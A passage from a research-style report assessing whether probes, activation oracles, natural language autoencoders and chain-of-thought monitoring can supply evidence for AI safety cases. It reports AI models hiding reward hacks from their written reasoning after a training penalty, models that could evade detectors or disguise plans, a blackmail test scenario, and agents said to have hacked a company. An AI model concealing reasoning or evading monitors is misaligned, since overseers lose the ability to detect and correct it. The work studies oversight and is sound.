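| 5% | 74.4% | 5,069 | 0.027% |

A developer who can check 5,000 flags gets much more reassurance from the same probes than one who can check only 1,000.

These figures are less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues had only 39 deceptive transcripts, and the detector caught 14 of them at a 2% false positive rate, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 23% to 52%. That false positive rate is also per turn, not per transcript. If harmless transcripts have 16 turns each, the average in the benchmark, and each turn has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the detector will flag about 28% of them. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model that reread the transcripts,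 so the probes could not use information that was in the original agent's activations but not in the text.

An AUROC of 0.943 looks better than this because it averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. A monitor with a 2% limit on false alarms has to separate bad cases from the most suspicious-looking harmless ones. Suppose every bad case scores higher than 97% of harmless cases but lower than the other 3%. The AUROC is then 0.97, yet a threshold that flags 2% of harmless cases catches no bad cases.

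Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar pattern in their BashArena tests. One of their probes and a Claude Haiku 5.5 monitor had almost equal AUROCs, 0.980 and 0.976 respectively. But at a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 73% of the sabotage steps and the monitor caught 35%. The monitor refused to assess some steps, and the researchers counted those refusals as flags, which may explain part of the difference.

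AUROC also doesn't measure whether anyone can choose a good threshold in advance. In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, the Goldowsky-Dill method had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so its scores contained some information about which replies were lies. But with the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary replies to instructions, it did hardly better than guessing.

A detector can provide stronger evidence about a large set of cases than about any one of them. Suppose reviewers investigate all of the roughly 2,000 flags from the 100,000 cases and find no bad cases, and that they would have recognised any they saw. If there were seven bad cases, and the detector had an independent 35.9% chance of catching each, it would miss all seven only about 4% of the time (0.641⁷). The developer could then be about 95% confident that there were fewer than seven, which is a useful claim for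 a safety case.

The calculation depends on the catch rate being right for the model's actual behaviour. A detector may stop being informative if developers use it as a training target, because the model can learn to evade the detector while keeping the behaviour. The model may also fail in ways the detector rarely catches. If it caught only 5% of failures, as the probe did with the maths organism's lies, the same clean result would rule out only the possibility of 59 or more bad cases.

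## Whether an explanation reads the model or guesses

An explainer can produce a fluent, plausible sentence that tells an auditor nothing about the model. Suppose the explainer for the coding assistant writes, "The model suspects that the user is testing whether it will report the failed check." If the assistant has no such suspicion, the sentence is a confabulation, a false but plausible statement. The explainer may instead have recovered the word "test" from the user's message and built a sentence around it, which is called text inversion. Or, because the explainer is also a language model, it may have learned about AI safety tests during its own training, recognised the scenario and supplied the suspicion itself, which is called borrowed knowledge.

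Text inversion and borrowed knowledge can both produce true sentences, but an auditor who cited one would present the prompt, or the explainer's guess about it, as evidence of the assistant's internal state.

Researchers can test for all of these problems. To find confabulations, they compare the explainer's statements with facts they know, most easily facts about the prompt. To test for text inversion, they give the same question to a language model that reads only the text. If that model does equally well, the explainer's success is no evidence that it extracted anything from the activations beyond the text. They can also take activations from identical words in different contexts and see whether the answers change. To test for borrowed knowledge, they withhold the activation and see whether the explainer still gives the same answer, or they pair an explainer with a model trained on different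 facts.

### Readers that see only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran several of these tests on the decoder from *LatentQA* and on Patchscopes, an older method that inserts an activation into a language model without training the model to read it. They use "privileged information" to mean information that someone can get from a model's internals but not by prompting it.

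Li and colleagues started with a benchmark from earlier research on both tools. The explainer receives activations from a text about a country, such as the United States, and has to name the country's currency. They gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, without any activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only reader was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the decoder, while Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With another small model, Ministral 8B, the text-only reader scored 68%, the decoder 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a tool reads anything beyond the text.

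The decoder could still have been reading something deeper than the original text and reaching the same answers. To test whether text inversion was possible, the researchers trained a separate model to rebuild the original text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the rebuilt text. Llama matched or beat the decoder on four of the six kinds of question.

In the most revealing test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people, giving each person a country, a favourite food and so on. The decoder named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted the associations of the person's name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts between people. After the shuffle, the explainers' answers matched the original facts better than the ones the model had learned. When both the names and the facts were made up, both tools scored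 zero on every question, although the model had learned the facts.

The researchers then reversed the arrangement, using an explainer that had learned the made-up facts and a model that had not. The explainer gave answers matching those facts 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful explainer would have scored zero. This is a little strict, because each question had at most ten possible answers. An explainer that had learned the list could be right 10% of the time by luck, though luck is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

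These were small models and early tools. Activation oracles later recovered some facts about invented people when given only a name, though most of their answers were wrong. Explainers can therefore provide some privileged information, but a developer who cites one would need to show that it did so in that particular case.

### Activation oracles on safety-relevant tasks

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the public oracles for Qwen3 models on problems unlike the oracles' training tasks. They asked 77 questions about the model's reasoning on maths, physics and logic problems, and a Claude model judged 49.4% of the responses to be vague or generic. More specific responses were often wrong. When the model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described the model as arranging the letters in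 "BANANA". Vague responses are a problem for a safety case because a response that fits almost any situation can never be counted as an error.

The researchers designed three tasks on which text inversion could not help. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle kept producing the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the real answer was 138 or −8,369.

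In another test, the model changed its answer after the user expressed a preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that no preference had influenced. Its AUROC was 0.60 on 20 transcripts.

The third task compared identical words from different situations. The model received either a complete problem, such as one giving a swimming pool's length and width, or a version with some information missing. The researchers found 54 phrases that fitted both situations, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. It gave the same answer in both situations for 53 of the phrases. This suggests that the oracle depends on the words, but if the model had not detected that anything was missing, its activations may have contained no sign of it for the oracle to find.

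The oracle did better at explaining why a model abandons a line of reasoning, though still not well. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, but a text-only reader could also get about half of those right. The researchers then edited earlier steps to change the model's reason, while keeping the words at the reading point the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before those words.

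Jakkli and colleagues investigated what Chinese models know about censored subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and found that the oracle could answer from its own knowledge instead of from the model's activations. The oracle started as a copy of the model under study, so it had learned the same facts. On some prompts it revealed more without any activations than with them. An auditor might have concluded that the oracle had found information hidden in the model, when the oracle would have given the same information regardless of what it read.

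The oracles did show some evidence of reading the activations on tasks closer to their training. The most important result for safety is that the oracle detected a weak "pirate" direction the researchers had added to the model's activations, even though the model's text looked normal to a text-only reader. The oracle was also better than a text-only reader at recovering the tokens just before an activation. On a multiple-choice test about why the model changed its approach, it scored 66% and a text-only reader scored 47%, but the test had only 15 questions, so the difference was three answers.

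### Repairing the oracles

*Building Better Activation Oracles* responds to these problems with four changes. The largest gain came from new training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations, so that text inversion would not be enough. The other three changes were training the oracle on text written by the model under study, giving it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and injecting those activations at twice the strength.

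The researchers also built AObench, a benchmark with 11 kinds of test, including identical words from different contexts, secret words, hidden numbers, and checks for vague or invented answers. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the four changes raised the overall result from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A combined score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and a specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial. When they trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a developer who can already name the problem has little reason to prefer an oracle to a probe.

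They also dispute one of Jakkli and colleagues' negative results. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any question, so an oracle can be right only half the time even if its probability of "Yes" is consistently higher when "Yes" is correct. On a test for sycophantic reasoning, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This bias may not fully explain the negative result, because the earlier score of 0.60 was also an AUROC, though it came from a larger model and only 20 transcripts.

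Asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers can remove many false ones. In the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers for each item and accepted one only if at least eight samples agreed. Accepted answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of items had an accepted answer. Out of 100 items, an auditor would get about 18 right answers, one wrong answer, and no answer for the other 81. The method also works only for errors that vary between samples. For example, an oracle that answers 10 to every arithmetic problem would pass the agreement test.

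The wording of the question is another source of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their oracles' scores shift by 10% after changes as simple as asking whether the assistant gave an answer out of ethical concern instead of why it gave that answer. On a question about getting past electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. An auditor who tries several wordings and reports only the most interesting answer could easily mislead reviewers, so a safety case should include every wording tried.

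### False statements in NLA descriptions

NLAs do not need a question, but they also confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text. On a passage about Korean history, the NLA correctly described the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty but named a source that the passage did not mention. As in this example, claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject.

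Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore looked for repeated themes and put little weight on single details. This is sensible, but the repeated claims don't independently confirm each other, because the same explainer produced every description and neighbouring activations have much in common. If the explainer tends to mistake one kind of situation for another, that mistake will recur too.

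Other checks were moderately reassuring. SAE features broadly agreed with the descriptions, though the features tend to be less specific, which makes agreement easier. Paraphrasing a description worsened the reconstruction only slightly, which suggests that the two halves of the NLA share no private code. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to tell whether any one claim was true.

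The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat over training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open-weight models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76–93% of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. An unsupported claim can still be true, but some were plainly invented. For a text about a singer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA correctly described a passage about someone's real name but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

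Yet a language model that read only these descriptions could answer 79–86% of classification questions about the original texts' topic, sentiment and other features. An NLA can therefore do well on a benchmark even when most of its individual claims lack support.

The training objective helps to explain this, because it never requires a description to rule out a false account of the same activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the consequences by using an NLA's own reconstructor to rank descriptions. It ranked the right description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this is hard to distinguish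 from guessing.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a library catalogue number is enough to find the right book but does not describe its contents. Even so, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out, reconstruction remains the main criterion that NLA users apply.

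Developers can reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which they used Claude Opus 4.8 to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate with little harm to most other abilities. When they applied the reward throughout training, however, the descriptions contained fewer false claims partly because they had become vague and hedged.

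### From the prompt to the model's thinking

These accuracy checks all test claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. A safety case needs claims about what the model believes or intends, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge their checks do not cover. If 80% of an NLA's claims about prompts were true, the share of true claims about the model's beliefs could be much lower, and nobody has the correct answers needed to measure it. Rewarding accuracy does not solve this either, since Bazzani and Mossing's judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state.

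Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer things about a text that the text did not state, such as the writer's native language or age group, or the period in which a book was written. Qwen answered once from the text and once from an NLA's descriptions of a few of Qwen's activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. Descriptions that merely repeated the text should not give Qwen this advantage, so the NLA seems to have revealed information that Qwen does not report when asked.

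There are two reasons for caution. First, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when reading the text alone, so the text contained the information for a good enough reader. Second, the NLA started as a copy of Qwen and was trained further, and it may have learned to draw these inferences itself from the parts of the text it recovered. A text-only comparison is therefore stricter when the reader is a stronger model.

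Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explainers help to predict behaviour in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected thousands of odd responses from models and varied the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 responses, answering that a function called with 10 and 2 returned values from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

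They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Claude could use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE, but none improved its predictions over the transcript alone. The tools influenced its answers, but misled it about as much as they helped. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

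The descriptions may still have been true. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, and no explainer could recover information that isn't there. But safety cases often depend on such claims, for instance that a model would still have behaved well if it had not suspected a test. On this evidence, a developer would do better to test these claims by changing the prompt and observing the model's behavior than by relying on an explainer.

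### Evaluation awareness without an answer key

The most ambitious use of NLAs in this area is detecting when a model recognizes that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody can observe the model's real beliefs to verify the results directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions in ways that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the NLA's measurements moved in the expected direction.

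The researchers described 50 random tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6, and an automated grader decided whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, the whole transcript counted as showing test awareness. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, so it classified the descriptions well, but this agreement doesn't measure whether the descriptions were true.

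The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. Among 50 transcripts from people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, the model never mentioned in its written output that it was being tested.

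Next, they changed the model's activations by adding or subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness. They had derived the direction by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the NLA's measurement and subtracting it lowered the measurement.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a formal multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a casual message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measurement fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

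The results fit the researchers' conclusion that NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness, but they are weaker evidence than they may appear. Only two of the 50 transcripts from ordinary use were flagged, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation with 6% of its transcripts flagged may not differ from ordinary use. The flagging rule is also very sensitive to rare mistakes. If each of 50 descriptions in a transcript had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, 4.9% of transcripts would be flagged (1 − 0.999^50).

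The tool can also underestimate a model's awareness of being tested. In the scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measured less awareness overall than the model had stated in its own writing, even though one NLA description read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measurements only to compare evaluations or conditions. A score of 20% does not mean that the model suspected a test 20% of the time.

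Šekrst and Geld's more basic objection is that the measurements would have changed in the same way if the NLA had detected an artificial-sounding prompt or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. On a programming benchmark, for example, some of the NLA's descriptions named the benchmark. The model may have recognised the benchmark, or the NLA may have recovered the format from the activation and identified the benchmark from that.

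Adding a direction does not settle this, even though the prompt stays the same. The researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA could have detected it whether or not the model used it to form any belief.

How much the objection matters depends on what the developer claims. The NLA's measurements are useful evidence if the developer claims only that one set of test prompts looks less artificial to the model than another. To claim that the model did not suspect a test, the developer needs something closer to ground truth. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that prints a sign when it recognises a test, which could provide approximate labels, but they did not try NLAs on it. It would also help to check whether a text-only reader flags the same transcripts.

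### Do unprompted descriptions deserve more weight?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to an unprompted description than to an oracle's answer, because a direct question suggests what to say. They base this on reasoning and their experience with both tools, but they don't compare error rates.

The argument is sound if an NLA rarely mentions testing when the model has not recognised a test. Suppose the model recognises a test in 10% of transcripts. An NLA mentions testing in 20% of those and 1% of the others, while an oracle asked directly answers "yes" in 80% of those and 40% of the others. When the NLA mentions testing, the chance that the model has recognised a test is

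(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 69%

When the oracle answers "yes", the same calculation gives only 18%.

But suggestion can also affect the evidence from an NLA. During the warm start, the NLA learned its style from Claude's summaries, which could mention a text's genre, so it may mention a "benchmark" or an "evaluation" merely because of this training. An auditor who searches hundreds of descriptions for something suspicious also has many chances to find it, which weakens the evidence much as a leading question would.

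An oracle's bias is easier to correct, because the auditor can ask the same question about activations from ordinary conversations and compare the answers. The sycophancy test shows that this can work, since the oracle's scores contained a strong signal even though its answers were no better than guessing. A prompted answer with a good comparison group can therefore be better evidence than an unprompted remark without one.

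The advantage also reverses when the tools find nothing. In the example above, the chance that the model has recognised a test falls from 10% to only 8.2% if the NLA does not mention testing, but to 3.6% if the oracle answers "no". The NLA would therefore be better for raising a suspicion and the oracle, despite its false alarms, for ruling it out.

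## Whether a model's own explanations count as evidence

An auditor could also ask the model to explain itself, instead of using separate tools to read its activations. The model is the broadest general explainer, because the auditor can ask about anything, and it is also the one that takes the least compute. Its explanations come in three forms. Many models write out their reasoning while they work on a task. A model can also answer questions afterwards about what it was doing. And developers can train a model to describe its own internals, using questions they have already answered by other means.

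### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Developers often have another language model monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes this as one of the most valuable ways to oversee advanced systems. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that such a monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

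The text may be unfaithful, however, meaning it does not reflect the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman describe several ways this can happen, each with its own test. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification, so researchers add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. A model may benefit from the extra computation that writing allows while the words reveal little about that computation, so researchers alter the reasoning and check whether performance drops as expected. A model may also encode information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should make it perform worse.

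Most of the early evidence came from tests in which researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, such as the line "Hint: B". If the model chooses B only when the cue is there, the cue must have affected its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that models often failed to mention cues that had changed their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

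A rate like 59% may not carry over to other kinds of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A developer who had tested only harmful hints would have thought that the model almost always acknowledged what influenced its answers.

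### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less candid. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally also applied a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacks) to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

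Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and mentioned 89 of those hacks in its reasoning. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks, it would hack 126 times by the end and mention about 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a 10% drop in hacking, even though the model was cheating more.

In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although it is only one comparison. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A safety case that relies on written reasoning should therefore describe any training pressure on that reasoning, even if it was accidental.

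### When the reasoning has to carry the work

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that written reasoning is useful evidence when a task requires it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so on a long enough task it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier experiments found unfaithful reasoning because the models did not need to reason to reach their answers. When a task requires reasoning, they expect a monitor to be able to follow it.

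The coding assistant from the earlier example could leave a failed check out of its report without any planning. To sabotage a large project over several days without being noticed, it would probably have to work out the plan in writing.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the claim must be even narrower. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, medical records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning, so the reasoning could not be a justification for an answer the model already had.

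The researchers then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. They sampled at least a thousand responses for each version of a record. If p₁ is the success rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, then the share of correct responses that the fact influenced is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, R is 20%. A faithful model should then cite the patient's sex as a reason in at least 20% of its correct responses.

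In the experiment, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a record entry called "query on thyroxine". The model almost never cited either as a reason, though it sometimes repeated them when copying out the record.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry seem to influence the model's answer mostly through its reasoning, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps that are about something else. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead took each fact into account only at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

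Bürger and colleagues suggest that a monitor will be able to detect something if the model has to spend many consecutive steps specifically on it. They have not tested this, and their experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. If they are right, clean reasoning is good evidence that a model did not work out an elaborate plan, but poor evidence against a slight bias towards, say, its developer's products.

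Even the claim about elaborate plans depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that this is changing. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks with no written reasoning. According to press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, the model's design lets it do more of its reasoning internally. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. A developer would have to measure again, for each new model, which dangerous tasks it can do without written reasoning.

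A model might also disguise a plan it has to write down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control the content of its reasoning substantially better than two earlier models, and Anthropic found a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for reasoning length. This result offers limited reassurance because Cheng says Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model. Davies and Bearman note that a model with this ability may never use it, and that disguising its reasoning could make it worse at the task.

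### Asking the model afterwards

Claude Opus 4.6 identified many evaluations as evaluations when the UK AI Security Institute asked afterwards, but it may have worked this out only then, from the transcript. A developer who wants to use such an answer as evidence of the model's earlier state has to show that the model can introspect, that is, report on its internal states instead of guessing from the text.

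*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2025, tests whether a model can report an internal state that it could not infer from the text. Lindsey tells the model that he may inject a "thought" into its mind. In some trials, he adds a direction representing a known concept to the model's activations, then asks the model what it detects. Because he knows which concept he added, he can tell a correct report from a confabulation.

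Some Claude models detected the injection and named the concept, with very few false alarms. But *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) reports a success rate of only about 20% for the best model. At that rate, a model's failure to report an injection is weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model never raises a false alarm, the lack of a report lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

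*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model played the assistant, a role it learns after being trained to predict text, so the ability seems to come largely from this later training. A developer therefore could not assume the ability would survive a change in training.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the model in Lindsey's experiment is detecting. Only the trials with an injection contain anything unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd, without being able to monitor its activations.

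Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result on the original types of trial, but often labelled the new trials as injections too. The researchers then asked the models to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

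They also re-examined experiments in which a model must predict labels that researchers derived from its own activations. Simple classifiers that used only the input words did as well as the model. Text-only readers exposed the same weakness in tests of activation verbalizers.

Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, and they do not claim that models are incapable of introspection. They also set a high standard for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent facts about its own representations. Accurate reports alone do not establish this, since a program could reliably report tampering just by checking whether an activation was unusually large. A safety case does not need introspection in the strong sense, because a developer could use such a program if its error rates were low. But the developer would need to know whether a report of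 something unusual meant tampering or just an odd prompt, and the models Singh and colleagues tested could not tell the two apart.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that the large open-weight models they tested could detect that something was wrong even when the models could not reliably say what. When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to name a common, concrete one. This is a serious problem for safety cases because an auditor usually wants to know the content of a state, such as whether the model suspected a test, and the models were least reliable about content.

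Fonseca Rivera fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to report concepts injected into it, and its accuracy on examples held out of training rose from 0.4% to 85%. However, an injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and a suspicion that the model forms by itself may not trigger whatever mechanism detects injections. Researchers also have no direct way to label such suspicions.

### Training a model to describe its internals

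In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used three tasks to train models to answer questions about internal states that arise from ordinary text.

In one task, the explainer received a sparse autoencoder feature and had to describe what activates it. The reference answers were automatically generated labels, which can be wrong in the same ways as the living-room feature's label.

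For the other two tasks, the researchers got the answers by intervening on the model under study. In activation patching, they ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether the next word changed, for instance from "France" to "Italy". The explainer had to predict the result from the original prompt, the location of the change and the inserted activations.

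The last task, input ablation, used multiple-choice questions with a hint. The researchers removed the hint and recorded whether the model's answer changed and, if so, to what. The explainer had to predict this result, which amounts to reporting whether the hint mattered.

Before training, Qwen3-8B was bad at predicting its own behaviour, getting 5% of the patching results and 9% of the hint results completely right. It predicted that the hint would make a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it did in about half. After training, Qwen got 64% of the patching results and 83% of the hint results right. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same questions about Qwen, got 54% and 58%.

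Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. Their results on features suggest another explanation. The table gives scores out of 100 for different explainers of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column measures agreement with the existing labels, and the second measures how well descriptions of whole activations predict where similar activations occur in the model.

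| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter started at random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter first trained to match activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

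Llama-3-8B, a different model, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did badly until Li and colleagues trained an adapter to translate the smaller model's activations into something close to the larger model's. An explainer may therefore do well because its activations resemble those of the model it explains, whether or not the two are the same model. Li and colleagues also think this similarity predicts performance.

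Similar activations do not explain the hint results as easily, because the explainer could answer those questions from the text alone. A copy of Qwen has an advantage on them because it can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint. This is a form of privileged access, but the copy may only be simulating Qwen's behaviour, not inspecting how Qwen reached its answer. The main comparison on this task also included only one other model, so it does not show whether a close relative of Qwen would do equally well.

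The choice between these readings affects which model a developer has to trust. If an explainer only needs to be similar to the model, an auditor could use an earlier version that does not have the suspected flaw. If the best explainer has to be a copy of the model, it may share the flaw and any tendency to conceal it. The model in these experiments did not strictly explain itself, because the researchers trained one copy to explain another that they left unchanged, and the training made the two copies different.

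### What each kind of report assumes about honesty

A developer depends least on a model's honesty when the model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, because even a deceptive model would have to write down something it could use later. The developer must still assume that the model is not disguising this work, and can support that assumption by showing that the model has little control over its reasoning and that training never penalised the content of that reasoning. When the model can do something without writing it down, the developer relies on the model to disclose it. The medical experiment shows that models leave things out even when they have no apparent reason to hide them.

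Relying on answers to later questions requires much stronger assumptions. The model must have registered the relevant state, still have access to it, and be willing to report it. A denial is weak evidence because a deceptive model would deny having a hidden goal, as would an honest model without one. A confession is more informative but can be false, as some confessions from the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B were.

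A developer can rely less on a model's honesty by treating its answer as a measurement. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored models' probabilities for "yes" and "no", and this worked nearly as well as a probe. Used this way, a model's answer to a fixed question is a narrow detector, and a reviewer can ask for its error rates as they would for any other detector.

A developer who relies on trained self-explanation assumes that a model which answers accurately when researchers can check will also do so when they cannot. Random checks can support part of this assumption. Suppose a trained explainer makes thousands of predictions about what would happen if someone removed part of a prompt. The developer could run the experiment for 300 of them, chosen at random after the explainer has answered. If all 300 are right, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate on such questions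 is below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The developer can't check answers about the model's goals this way, because nobody yet has an experiment that reveals the right answer.

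## What outsiders can check and what published safety cases rely on

A developer who checks 300 of a model's answers at random may be satisfied that the rest are reliable. An outside reviewer will also want to know who drew the sample and whether anyone else can repeat the experiments. Tools that read activations raise the same questions, and the answers depend on both the tool and what the developer shares.

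### What a reviewer needs

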